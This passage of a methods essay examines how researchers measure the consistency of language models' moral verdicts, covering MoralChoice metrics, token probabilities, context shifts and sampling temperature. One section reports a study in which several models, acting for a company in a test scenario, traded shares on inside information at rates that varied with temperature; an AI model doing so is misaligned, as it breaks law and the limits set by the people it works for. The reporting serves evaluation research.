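Choices between gambles provide better evidence. In experiments by Birnbaum and a colleague, 18 of 136 people reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of trials to another at least once. If the answers were independent, any one such reversal would have a probability below one in a million. These people seem to have changed their preferences between blocks, and their answers were not separate random draws. Regenwetter's side replies that their statistical test assumed independence, but the random-preference model itself does not require it. The finding is therefore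 stronger evidence against fresh draws on every choice than against varying preferences. Moral preferences might also behave differently from preferences between gambles.

### What carries over to language models

A language model's answers from fresh conversations are independent, so a researcher who repeats a question doesn't need to shuffle the layout or insert other questions between repeats. Memory becomes a problem again when several questions share a conversation. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) test this in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* by showing the model each choice between gambles either on its own or with a record of its ten most recent choices.

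Song and colleagues also applied the random-preference condition, along with other tests of orderly preference, to 20 language models. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's first token, whereas testing people requires many repeated trials. They found substantial, systematic violations of orderly preference in many models, though again only for gambles.

Answers from fresh conversations are independent by design, so comparing agreement within and between sessions can no longer separate the two views in the debate about true answers. The "true answer" to a single prompt is just the more probable verdict, and the "error rate" is the probability of the other one. Testing whether the model has a stable policy behind its variation requires different evidence.

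The repeated-flip criterion doesn't depend on settling that debate. If the probability of "wrong" is 0.9 on both versions, the same flip will appear twice on 1.6% of pairs whether the minority answers are errors or passing preferences. The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay fixed between runs. Song and colleagues excluded commercial models partly because providers often update the underlying systems, which can change a model's results even if its version name stays the same. An update between the two runs would be like a person changing their mind between sessions.

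The criterion can also miss a systematic inconsistency. Suppose a language model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 for Leeds and 0.7 for Bristol. It will show the same flip twice on only about 8% of pairs. Under the true-and-error model, this would be one true answer, "wrong", with error rates of 0.10 and 0.30, because a difference is true only when there is a threshold flip, meaning that the more probable verdict changes. For a person, the higher error rate might just mean that one version was harder to read, but for a language model it means the 20-point shift in advice described earlier.

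## MoralChoice: verdict probabilities instead of single answers

To detect a shift like that, a researcher must estimate the verdict probability on each version. Estimating verdict probabilities for moral questions goes back to 2023, when Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 language models and asked every question many times. They also asked each question in several forms, because a model can look undecided either when it has no clear preference or when it has a clear preference that changes with the form of the question.

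### The survey

The MoralChoice survey consists of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The team built them around ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not cheat". In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. In one, a marathon runner can stay on the route or take a shortcut that would save several minutes, probably without anyone noticing. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better. For example, a terminally ill woman in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

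GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity scenarios. Three annotators judged each one, and the team kept those in which a majority found one action clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity set, the team wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an earlier OpenAI model generate more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases.

The models ranged from Google's flan-t5-small, with 80 million parameters, to GPT-4. All are several generations old, so the results for particular models are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the method.

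MoralChoice presents each scenario to each model in three templates. The A/B template labels the two actions A and B and asks for a letter. The Repeat template asks the model to copy out the action it would take. The Compare template asks whether it prefers one action over the other, yes or no. Each template is used with the actions in both orders, which makes six question forms. The forms don't differ in any morally relevant way, so they work like the two versions of a pair.

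Scherrer and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and began a new conversation for every question. They collected 5 answers per form for low-ambiguity scenarios and 10 for high-ambiguity ones, which gives 30 or 60 answers per scenario from each model.

### Two ways to look undecided

Let $p_z$ be the action likelihood, or verdict probability, of a given action when the question has form $z$. The marginal action likelihood is its average over all $Z$ forms:

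$$\bar p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z p_z$$

The marginal action likelihood is the chance that the model chooses a given action when the question form is picked at random. Scherrer and colleagues choose to weight the forms equally, but point out that nobody knows how users will phrase their questions and that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. For two actions, the entropy of a probability $p$ is

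$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses each of the two actions half the time. An 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.72. Like self-disagreement, entropy measures how mixed the answers are, but on a different scale.

This formula gives the action entropy, $H(p_z)$, when applied to a single form. Averaging the action entropies of the six forms gives the average question-form entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's choice is when the wording stays fixed. Applying the formula to the marginal action likelihood gives the marginal action entropy, $H(\bar p)$, which also includes any variation between forms.

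The last measure is question-form consistency. It starts from a divergence, a number that shows how far the probabilities on one form are from the average over all forms:

$$D_z = p_z\log_2\frac{p_z}{\bar p} + (1-p_z)\log_2\frac{1-p_z}{1-\bar p}$$

The average of $D_z$ over the forms is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Question-form consistency is 1 minus that average, so it equals 1 when every form has the same verdict probability and falls as the probabilities differ more.

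These definitions fit together. Writing out the logarithms shows that

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z D_z$$

The total uncertainty is the uncertainty within forms plus the divergence between them. The excess flip rate comes from the same kind of split, but uses self-disagreement instead of entropy and the squared probability shift instead of the divergence.

Two hypothetical models answering the marathon question show why the split is useful. Model C is unsure, and chooses to stay on the route with probability 0.65 whatever the form of the question. Model D is confident, but its answers depend on the template. In the Repeat template it nearly always stays on the route. In the A/B template it nearly always answers "A", and in the Compare template it nearly always answers "yes", so in both of these its choice depends on which action comes first.

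| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| A/B, route first | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| A/B, shortcut first | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Repeat, route first | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Repeat, shortcut first | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Compare, route first | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Compare, shortcut first | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| **Marginal action likelihood** | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Marginal action entropy** | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Average question-form entropy** | 0.93 | 0.29 |
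| **Question-form consistency** | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Pooling all the answers would hide the difference between these models, because both stay on the route 65% of the time. Model C's inconsistency is sampling noise. When asked the same question twice in the same words, it gives different verdicts 46% of the time. Most of Model D's inconsistency is systematic. Its verdict changes only about 10% of the time when the same question is repeated, but about 90% of the time when the order of the actions in the A/B question is swapped.

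Scherrer and colleagues used these measures to explain why six of the smallest models had a high marginal entropy even on low-ambiguity scenarios, where the right choice should have been obvious. Three of them, all from OpenAI, resembled Model D. They were fairly certain on each form, but their choices depended on the order of the actions and on the template. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, resembled Model C. They were unsure on every form but fairly consistent between forms. The researchers warn that models like D are hard to interpret because they seem to hold specific beliefs that change with the wording.

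In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the researchers expected, but several of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, split their probability about 80–20 between the two actions on average. To find out whether these models preferred the same actions, the researchers first used the measures to exclude every model that was inconsistent or uncertain. Among the rest, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between their marginal action likelihoods. Including a model like D would have made the comparison hard to interpret, since its marginal likelihoods partly reflect a tendency to answer "A".

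The way unusable answers were handled can distort all these figures. The researchers left out refusals and other unusable answers, and they set a model's probability on a form to 0.5 if it gave no usable answer to that form. Suppose a model stays on the route with probability 0.95 on five forms and always refuses the sixth. Its consistency falls from 1 to 0.86, although no usable answer depended on the wording. Unusable answers were rare for most models, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 refused relatively often on the high-ambiguity scenarios.

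### How chance lowers the consistency score

Model C's true consistency score is 1, but nobody can observe it. With five answers per form, a researcher can only observe shares in multiples of 0.2. Even if the wording has no effect, the shares for the six forms will rarely all be equal. Chance therefore inflates the measured divergence, just as it inflates the naive estimate of the squared shift.

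How large is the effect? When the forms differ only a little, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly the variance of the $p_z$ divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If chance is the only source of variation, each observed share has a variance of $p(1-p)/M$. The shares vary slightly less around their own average than around the true probability, which brings in a factor of $(Z-1)/Z$. Dividing cancels $p(1-p)$ and leaves

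$$\text{expected divergence from chance} \approx \frac{Z-1}{2ZM}$$

With six forms and five answers per form, that is 5/60, or 0.083 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this equals 0.12 bits. Scherrer and colleagues treat an entropy of 0.7 as roughly an 80–20 split, which is true only in base 2, so their scores are comparable with the value in bits.

The formula is the author's own approximation, and it fails near probabilities of 0 and 1. If a model chooses the same action 99% of the time on every form, all 30 answers agree in about three scenarios out of four, and the observed divergence is then exactly 0. The next table gives the divergence expected from chance alone, which the author calculated from the binomial distribution without the approximation.

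| True probability on all six forms | 5 answers per form | 10 answers per form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Approximation | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Scherrer and colleagues call a model inconsistent if its score is below 0.6, which means a divergence above 0.4. Chance alone produces a much smaller divergence on average, so the main diagnosis still holds, and the three OpenAI models did respond to the wording.

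Chance matters more for smaller differences. A model that splits 80–20 on every form would score about 0.85 in the low-ambiguity survey, while one that splits 99–1 would score about 0.98. The first looks more sensitive to wording, even though neither responds to it. The score also depends on the number of answers per form. The high-ambiguity scenarios had twice as many, so a model that is equally unsure on both sets would look more consistent on the ambiguous one. Similarly, if two studies tested the same model with different values of $M$, it would look more consistent in the study with the larger $M$.

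Small samples also make a model look more certain than it is. Five answers often agree by chance, which gives an observed entropy of 0. For a true split of 80–20, the average question-form entropy from five answers is 0.55 instead of 0.72. The total entropy uses all 30 answers and is nearly correct, so the uncertainty missing within forms is counted as divergence between them. This makes Model C look a little like Model D. Small samples also affect which models are classed as uncertain. Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold at an entropy of 0.7 to mark an 80–20 split, but with five answers per form, a model's true split has to be close to 70–30 before its average score reaches 0.7.

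We could remove the bias in the squared shift exactly by dividing by $M-1$ in the right place. Entropy has no such correction, because the expected value of anything calculated from $M$ answers is a polynomial in $p$, and entropy isn't a polynomial. A researcher can still estimate the chance level by pooling a scenario's 30 answers, splitting them at random into six groups of five, calculating the divergence, and averaging the results over many repetitions. This average is the right amount to subtract for a model whose answers don't depend on the wording, and somewhat too much for other models. A simpler method is to calculate the excess flip rate for each of the 15 pairs of forms and average the results, since that estimate is unbiased.

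### Token probabilities

Reading the model's token probabilities directly would avoid all these complications, which come from estimating a probability from a handful of answers. Scherrer and colleagues sampled instead because too many texts can express the same choice, and because in 2023 the services for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did not provide token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can read these probabilities, but researchers using a commercial service get only what the provider returns.

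The first obstacle goes away if the answer is a single token. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, worked with 32 models whose weights are public. Their scenarios come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each scenario describes two outcomes, Case 1 and Case 2. The researchers began the model's answer for it with the word "Case", so that the next token would almost certainly be "1" or "2". They then took the model's scores for those two tokens, $l_1$ and $l_2$, and calculated

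$$p_1 = \frac{e^{l_1}}{e^{l_1} + e^{l_2}}$$

This is the temperature formula from earlier, with $T = 1$ and a vocabulary of two tokens. Putting $p_1$ into the entropy formula gives the uncertainty of that one choice, without any sampling error. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from ten sampled answers can easily be off by 16 percentage points.

Kwon and colleagues also report a confidence score, $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. It expands to $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which is 1 minus twice the self-disagreement. For example, an 80–20 split has a self-disagreement of 32% and a confidence of 0.36. Confidence differed much more between models than between types of dilemma. Most models in Google's Gemma family were confident on all types, while Meta's Llama models tended to be unsure. That difference alone would make their raw flip rates differ in a paired test.

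Kwon and colleagues split total entropy into an average within prompts and a remainder between prompts, using the same algebra that splits uncertainty within and between question forms. However, their prompts are different scenarios, so a high remainder (the mutual information) is compatible with good judgment: the model may simply be responding to who would die. A high value between forms of the same question is a fault, because the form should not change the model's choice. The matching formulas therefore don't justify comparing the two numbers.

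Token probabilities and sampled verdicts can also differ for the same prompt, because a token probability describes only one position in one text. After the word "Case", the tokens "1" and "2" together had an average probability of 0.984, so dividing by their sum changed little. But that figure doesn't measure how often the model would have begun with "Case" on its own. It might have refused, hedged or asked a question, and users would see those answers. Sampling captures them, but it adds noise and requires turning free text into verdicts. Kwon and colleagues used both methods. They measured uncertainty from token scores, but they compared the models' choices with human ones using text generated at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7.

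Token probabilities fit worst when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose a reasoning model thinks about the marathon question, and 60% of its chains of reasoning lead to the route and 40% to the shortcut. By the time it writes the verdict, the reasoning has already settled the matter, so the final token may have a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads that number will conclude that the model is almost certain. Asking again produces a new chain of reasoning, and the verdict changes about 48% of the time. The probability we want is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might produce:

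$$P(\text{verdict}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{verdict} \mid r)$$

The final token's probability gives only the last factor, for one $r$. To estimate the sum, the researcher still has to sample many chains of reasoning, which token probabilities were meant to avoid.

### Adding context that matters

The question forms change only how a question is presented. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same method to measure the effect of changing the situation itself. They kept the high-ambiguity scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one action breaks the rule at stake. They then had GPT-4o write at most three variations of each and removed the unnatural ones. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base scenarios.

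In one of them, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In the relational variation, the hostages are "your family". Every variation is meant to make breaking the rule more tempting.

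Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered the six question forms ten times each at a temperature of 1, giving 60 answers per version of a scenario. Their main measure is the probability shift, calculated from marginal action likelihoods. If a model chooses to kill the leader with a probability of 0.30 in the base scenario and 0.42 when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.12. Averaging over the forms first keeps a habit such as answering "A" from being mistaken for a moral preference.

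For a single scenario, such a shift could be noise. With 60 answers on each side, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 9 percentage points if the true probabilities are near 0.5. But the researchers average the signed shifts over the 138 to 269 scenarios that have a given variation, so chance differences mostly cancel and the remaining sampling error is less than one percentage point.

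Sauter and Schirmer used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to put an interval around each average shift. Each resample is a set of the same size as the original, drawn at random from the observed shifts with replacement. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resamples' averages. Most average shifts lay between 0.05 and 0.15, nearly always towards breaking the rule, and most intervals excluded 0. The consequentialist variation had the largest effect overall, but the size depended on the rule. The shift was only 0.004 for "Do not cheat" under that variation, but reached 0.157 for "Do not deprive of pleasure" under the relational one.

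Models that rarely broke the rules in the base scenarios shifted about as much as the others. Reasoning made little difference in the two models tested with it. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B, whose consequentialist shift fell from 0.175 to 0.116. The other changes were at most 0.015.

More sampling would not make these shifts go away, but they are not necessarily inconsistencies. On most moral views, whether an act prevents further deaths is relevant to whether it is right, so it would seem a flaw if a model's verdicts didn't reflect it. The relational variation is more debatable, because some people think we owe more to our families and others think the rules against killing apply regardless. The emotional variation is the hardest to justify, since anyone can infer that hostages are terrified without hearing the recording. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much a model's verdicts ought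 to shift.

People's choices also shift. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the share choosing to break the rule rose by 8 percentage points under the consequentialist variation, 11 under the emotional one and 12 under the relational one. A similar shift in a model is therefore hard to treat as a malfunction, although people could be wrong too.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shift any added sentence would have caused. The consequentialist and emotional variations make the text 10 to 13 words longer on average, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's remark about the weather shows that a few irrelevant words can sometimes change a verdict. Length is a less plausible explanation for the relational variation, which adds only one or two words on average. There is also no obvious reason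 why an irrelevant addition would push verdicts so regularly in one direction.

### Reversals across 0.5

An average shift of 10 percentage points may never change which action a model prefers. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report a "flip rate", the share of scenarios in which the more probable action changes. It counts only probability shifts that cross 0.5, so it is not the share of pairs with different single verdicts. A shift from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip, but a shift from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

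Estimating each probability from 60 answers removes most chance flips, but not when the true probability is close to 0.5. The author calculates that if a model's true probability is 0.5 on both versions, the two estimates will fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about half the time. At a true probability of 0.6 this happens in about one scenario in nine, and at 0.7 in about one in a thousand. A model with many near-even scenarios will therefore flip often even if the context has no effect. A small real shift is also enough to move a near-even scenario across 0.5.

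Sauter and Schirmer calculate the boundary mass, the share of base scenarios in which the marginal action likelihood lies within a chosen distance of 0.5. With a distance of 0.1, it counts scenarios with likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. If a model has a high flip rate and a high boundary mass, many of its flips may come from indecision. As expected, models with a higher boundary mass generally had a higher flip rate.

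DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 did not follow that pattern. Their boundary mass was low, but they often reversed their preferred action under the emotional or consequentialist variation. On the 108 scenarios that have all three variations, the two largest DeepSeek models had a boundary mass of 6.5%, or seven scenarios, compared with an average of 17% for models under ten billion parameters. With only seven scenarios near even, most of DeepSeek-V3's reversals must have started below 0.4 or above 0.6, where the probability has to move by more than 10 percentage points to cross 0.5. Chance rarely produces a shift that large with 60 answers per version. Nearly all the large shifts were also towards breaking the rule, while chance would have produced about as many in the other direction.

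However, boundary mass uses the average over question forms, so a model that always answers "A" or "yes" can have a marginal likelihood close to 0.5 without being uncertain on any single form. The scenario would then count as near-even, even though repeated sampling would give almost the same estimate every time. Reporting the average question-form entropy for near-even scenarios would show which of them involve uncertainty within individual forms and which only reflect a bias toward answers such as "A" or "yes".

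## What temperature does to measured consistency

Scherrer and colleagues collected all their answers at a temperature of 1, as did Sauter and Schirmer. A lower temperature reduces sampling noise by making a model repeat itself more often, but the flips that remain aren't necessarily systematic. An early study concluded that moral consistency doesn't depend on temperature.

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, from one with 125 million parameters up to GPT-4, all now long out of date. It took 10,000 questions from an existing collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots and used a language model to write five paraphrases of each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a tenth of the paraphrases, and the other models answered all of them. A language model then reduced each question and answer to a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle behind the answer. In one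 example used to guide this step, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is "It is never worth it", and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win."

The score, Semantic Graph Entropy or SaGE, measures how alike the five answers or the five rules are. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and computes a similarity for every two texts. Each text then gets a weight, which is its share of the total similarity:

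$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{sim}(i,j)}{\sum_k \sum_j \text{sim}(k,j)}$$

Bonagiri and colleagues take the entropy of these weights, multiply it by the average similarity, and rescale the result so that a higher score should mean more consistency. The entropy adds very little. It reaches its maximum when all five texts are identical, because they all have the same weight, but it also reaches its maximum when all five are completely unrelated, for the same reason. If four are identical and the fifth has nothing in common with them, it is still at 95% of the maximum. Differences between scores must therefore come almost entirely from the average similarity. (The signs in the printed formulas would also give scores above 1, so the published scores probably come from a slightly different calculation.)

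The models scored between 0.243 and 0.681 on their answers, with GPT-3.5 Turbo highest. Bonagiri and colleagues took this as evidence that even the best models are morally inconsistent. But the results include no baseline for repeated answers to the same question. Five such answers would also differ in wording, and we can't tell how far below 1 they would score.

In the temperature experiment, the researchers took 500 questions and compared asking each one five times with asking five paraphrases of it, at several temperatures. The consistency score for repeated questions fell as the temperature rose, while the score for paraphrases hardly changed. They concluded that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model.

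The score measures how similar the answers' wording is, not whether their verdicts agree. "It was wrong of Dana to go" and "It was not wrong of Dana to go" share nearly all their words but give opposite verdicts. "Yes, her brother was counting on her" gives the same verdict as the first sentence in very different words. Paraphrased questions tend to get differently worded answers even at a low temperature, so raising the temperature may not lower the similarity much further. The score would then stay about the same whether or not the verdicts changed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked the score against human annotators' judgments of whether answers meant the same thing, but the correlation was only 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules of thumb.

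Even if we accept the score, the two results together indicate that the systematic part of the variation depends on temperature, though the total may not. The gap between the scores for repeated questions and for paraphrases shows how much paraphrasing lowers similarity beyond what repetition alone does, which is the counterpart of the excess flip rate. If the score for repeated questions falls as the temperature rises and the score for paraphrases stays the same, the gap narrows.

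### Two pairs with the same shift

For a verdict that consists of a single token, with only two candidates, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let $p$ be the probability of "wrong" at a temperature of 1. Its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the temperature formula raises them to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. A probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. At $T = 0.4$ the odds become $1.5^{2.5} = 2.76$, which is a probability of 0.73, and at $T = 0$ the probability is 1. Probabilities below one half move towards 0 in the same way.

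At a temperature of 1, the probability of "wrong" might be 0.6 for Leeds and 0.4 for Bristol in one pair, and 0.95 for Leeds and 0.75 for Bristol in another. The shift is 20 percentage points in both pairs.

| Pair at $T = 1$ | Temperature | Flip rate | Average self-disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| | 0.4 | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
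| 0.95 and 0.75 | 1 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 4 points |
| | 0.4 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 0.4 points |
| | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

At a temperature of 0, the first pair always flips and the second never does, so the test detects only threshold flips and no longer measures the size of the shift. It needs one answer per version to settle a question for which Sauter and Schirmer needed 60. But it misses the shift in the second pair, even though people who use the model at a temperature of 1 get advice that shifts by 20 points with the city.

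An average over many pairs can hide these changes. Suppose 36 of 100 pairs are like the first and 64 are like the second. The average flip rate is 36% at temperatures of both 0 and 1, but dips to about 26% in between. A researcher who tested only 0 and 1 would conclude that temperature makes no difference, even though every pair's flip rate differs between them. So even a flat line for verdicts would not have established that consistency is intrinsic.

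Using the same temperature for every model does not make the comparison between them fair. If one model's token scores are twice as far apart as another's, its token probabilities at a temperature of 1 are the same as the other's at 0.5.

### Less noise, more variance

Miller makes a related argument about tests with right answers, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to get a more precise average score, but this can backfire. Miller gives two examples, both using true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token.

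When the probability of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance of these probabilities is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so the variance triples to 1/4. A single answer per question has the same total variance at both settings, because at a temperature of 1 the random draws add 1/6 to the 1/12. Repeated sampling can average away that 1/6, but at a temperature of 0 all the variance is between questions, and the only way to reduce its effect is to write more questions.

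Setting the temperature to 0 also changes the average in the second example. If the probabilities vary evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 2/3. Three quarters of them lie above 1/2, so at a temperature of 0 the average rises to 3/4, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The variance between questions grows about fivefold.

The same thing happens in a paired moral test. In the mixture of 36 and 64 pairs, every pair has an excess of 4 points at a temperature of 1, so a researcher who knew the probabilities exactly would get the right average from any selection of pairs. At a temperature of 0, each pair has an excess of either 0 or 100 points. The average over 100 pairs drawn at random from such a population would typically miss the true average of 36 by about 5 points, no matter how often the researcher repeated the questions. Miller advises changing the temperature only to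 study the model at the new setting.

### When the model explains itself first

These calculations assume that the verdict is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well, and no simple rule connects the verdict's probability at one temperature to its probability at another.

Lowering the temperature can make a model's majority verdict less common. Suppose a model's answer about Dana can open in three ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a defence of her free Saturday and the verdict "not wrong". The other two, one about the promise and one about her brother's feelings, have a probability of 0.3 each and lead to "wrong". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "wrong" 60% of the time. At 0.5, the formula squares the three probabilities and rescales them, and "wrong" falls to 53%. At 0, the model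 always takes the most likely opening and never answers "wrong". If the verdict were a single token with the same 60% probability at a temperature of 1, "wrong" would instead rise to 69% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.

The best evidence that real models behave in complicated ways comes from an appendix by Libert and colleagues. They used a published scenario in which a model acting for a company can trade shares on inside information. They counted how often seven models did so at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 answers at each setting.

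Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rule in 5.3% of answers at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. The one-token rule doesn't allow that fall, because under it a rate that starts near 0 can only rise towards one half. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30% at 0.7 and above. More than half of that rise came before 0.3, so the rate was 16% or more by then. Given a rate of 30% at a temperature of 1, the one-token rule would predict about 6% at 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76% and fell slightly as the temperature rose.

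DeepSeek's rate may rise because its single most likely line of text leads to compliance while many less likely ones lead to the trade, but this is a guess, since Libert and colleagues report only the rates. In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, an earlier account of the same kind of sweep with six models, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) similarly suggest that randomness sometimes helps Mistral leave a path that leads to a violation.

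In a paired test, two DeepSeek answers to this one prompt would disagree about 10% of the time at a temperature of 0 and about 50% of the time at 0.6. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different raw flip rates just because they used different temperatures.

### Why temperature 0 still produces flips

The sweep shows that Mistral's answers varied even at a temperature of 0. Bonagiri and colleagues write that the response becomes completely deterministic at that setting, which is true of the formula but not in practice. If Mistral had always given the same answer, its violation rate would have been 0% or 100%. The rate was between 59% and 76%, so two answers to the identical prompt disagreed 36–48% of the time.

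Libert and colleagues also repeated runs of 300 answers six times at a fixed temperature. The violation rate varied by 3–10 percentage points between runs, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this. Neither their paper nor Henselmans and Prinzhorn's summary specifies whether the figure is the gap between the highest and lowest run or a standard deviation. The distinction affects how the figure compares with chance. With a true rate of $p$, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/300}$, and the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs averages about 2.5 times that.

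| True violation rate | Standard deviation between runs | Average gap, highest to lowest of six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 points | 7.3 points |
| 30% or 70% | 2.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |

If "3–10 points" is a gap, chance alone is enough to explain it. At a rate of 50%, about one in seven sets of six runs would show a gap of 10 points or more. If it is a standard deviation, the upper end is more than three times what chance would produce, so the violation probability must have changed from one run to the next.

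On either reading, the answers at temperature 0 were not deterministic, because deterministic runs would have matched exactly. If the figure is a gap, the model has a verdict probability at temperature 0, as at any other setting, and quadrupling the number of answers would halve the variation. If it is a standard deviation, collecting more answers in one session would not reduce the variation much, and researchers would have to spread them over several days. The gap reading seems more likely, because it needs no extra cause. Publishing the six counts for each model would show which reading is correct.

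A model's scores can vary between runs even when nothing is drawn at random. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's token scores come from a huge number of such additions. When a provider's servers process requests in batches, the size of the batch can determine how the software splits up and orders the additions. The same prompt can therefore get very slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

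A difference that small matters only when the top two tokens are almost tied. It can then change which one ranks first, and every later token may differ as a result. This can happen at hundreds of points in an answer of several hundred words, but at only one in a one-word verdict, so we expect models that explain themselves first to vary more. Engineers can write routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but someone using a commercial service can't require it to use them.

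Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much variation remains at a temperature of 0. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, two of them about ethics, and said which answer was better. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials on a task that go against the majority, which is lower than the self-disagreement unless the model is perfectly consistent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was still 50% at a temperature of 0.

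Part of that fall comes from the smaller number of trials. Each task had 50 trials at a temperature of 1 but only 10 at 0, and small samples understate this kind of flip rate, as they did in the kidney study. A model equally likely to give either answer would have an average measured flip rate of 44% with 50 trials but only 38% with 10.

Some of the inconsistency that remains at temperature 0 may not be noise. Yagubyan says the likely cause is numerical variation in the service, but the protocol also shuffled which of the two answers came first, and both models were sensitive to that order on most tasks. The two orders are different prompts. A deterministic judge that always preferred the first answer would pick each answer about half the time, which is the pattern a 50% flip rate describes. In a paired moral test, we would call that systematic inconsistency. Separating order effects from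 noise would require repeated trials with the order fixed.

Many moral studies use a model to read verdicts from free text, and that model's temperature can also affect measured consistency. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute called its grading model without setting a temperature. The provider applied its default of 1.0, so borderline items passed on one run and failed on the next. Setting the grader's temperature to 0 did not make it deterministic. A researcher could hold the tested model's answers fixed and still record flips that come from the grader.

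### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Some recent models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to a third-party guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a user sets the temperature to anything but the default. The guide adds that Anthropic never promised identical outputs at 0. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, confirms that the model no longer supports the setting, but there the service ignores it instead of returning an error. This is worse for research, because anyone who ran a temperature sweep through such a service would see no effect and might conclude that the model's moral judgments don't depend on temperature.

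Older Claude models allow more choice of temperature. AWS's *Request and Response*, the general documentation for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, lists temperature as an optional setting from 0 to 1 with a default of 1. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. *Temperature-Variety Calibration Results*, an unsigned test note from March 2026, gives 1.0 as the lowest temperature that GPT-5.2 accepts. Its tests of Google's Gemini Flash and xAI's Grok Fast went up to 2.0. People who run models with published weights on their own machines can choose any temperature.

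Other settings may now matter as much as temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, users choose an effort level and can turn off extended thinking only at "high" effort or below. Since reasoning before the verdict changes how the verdict varies, two studies of that model could measure different levels of consistency just because they used different settings.

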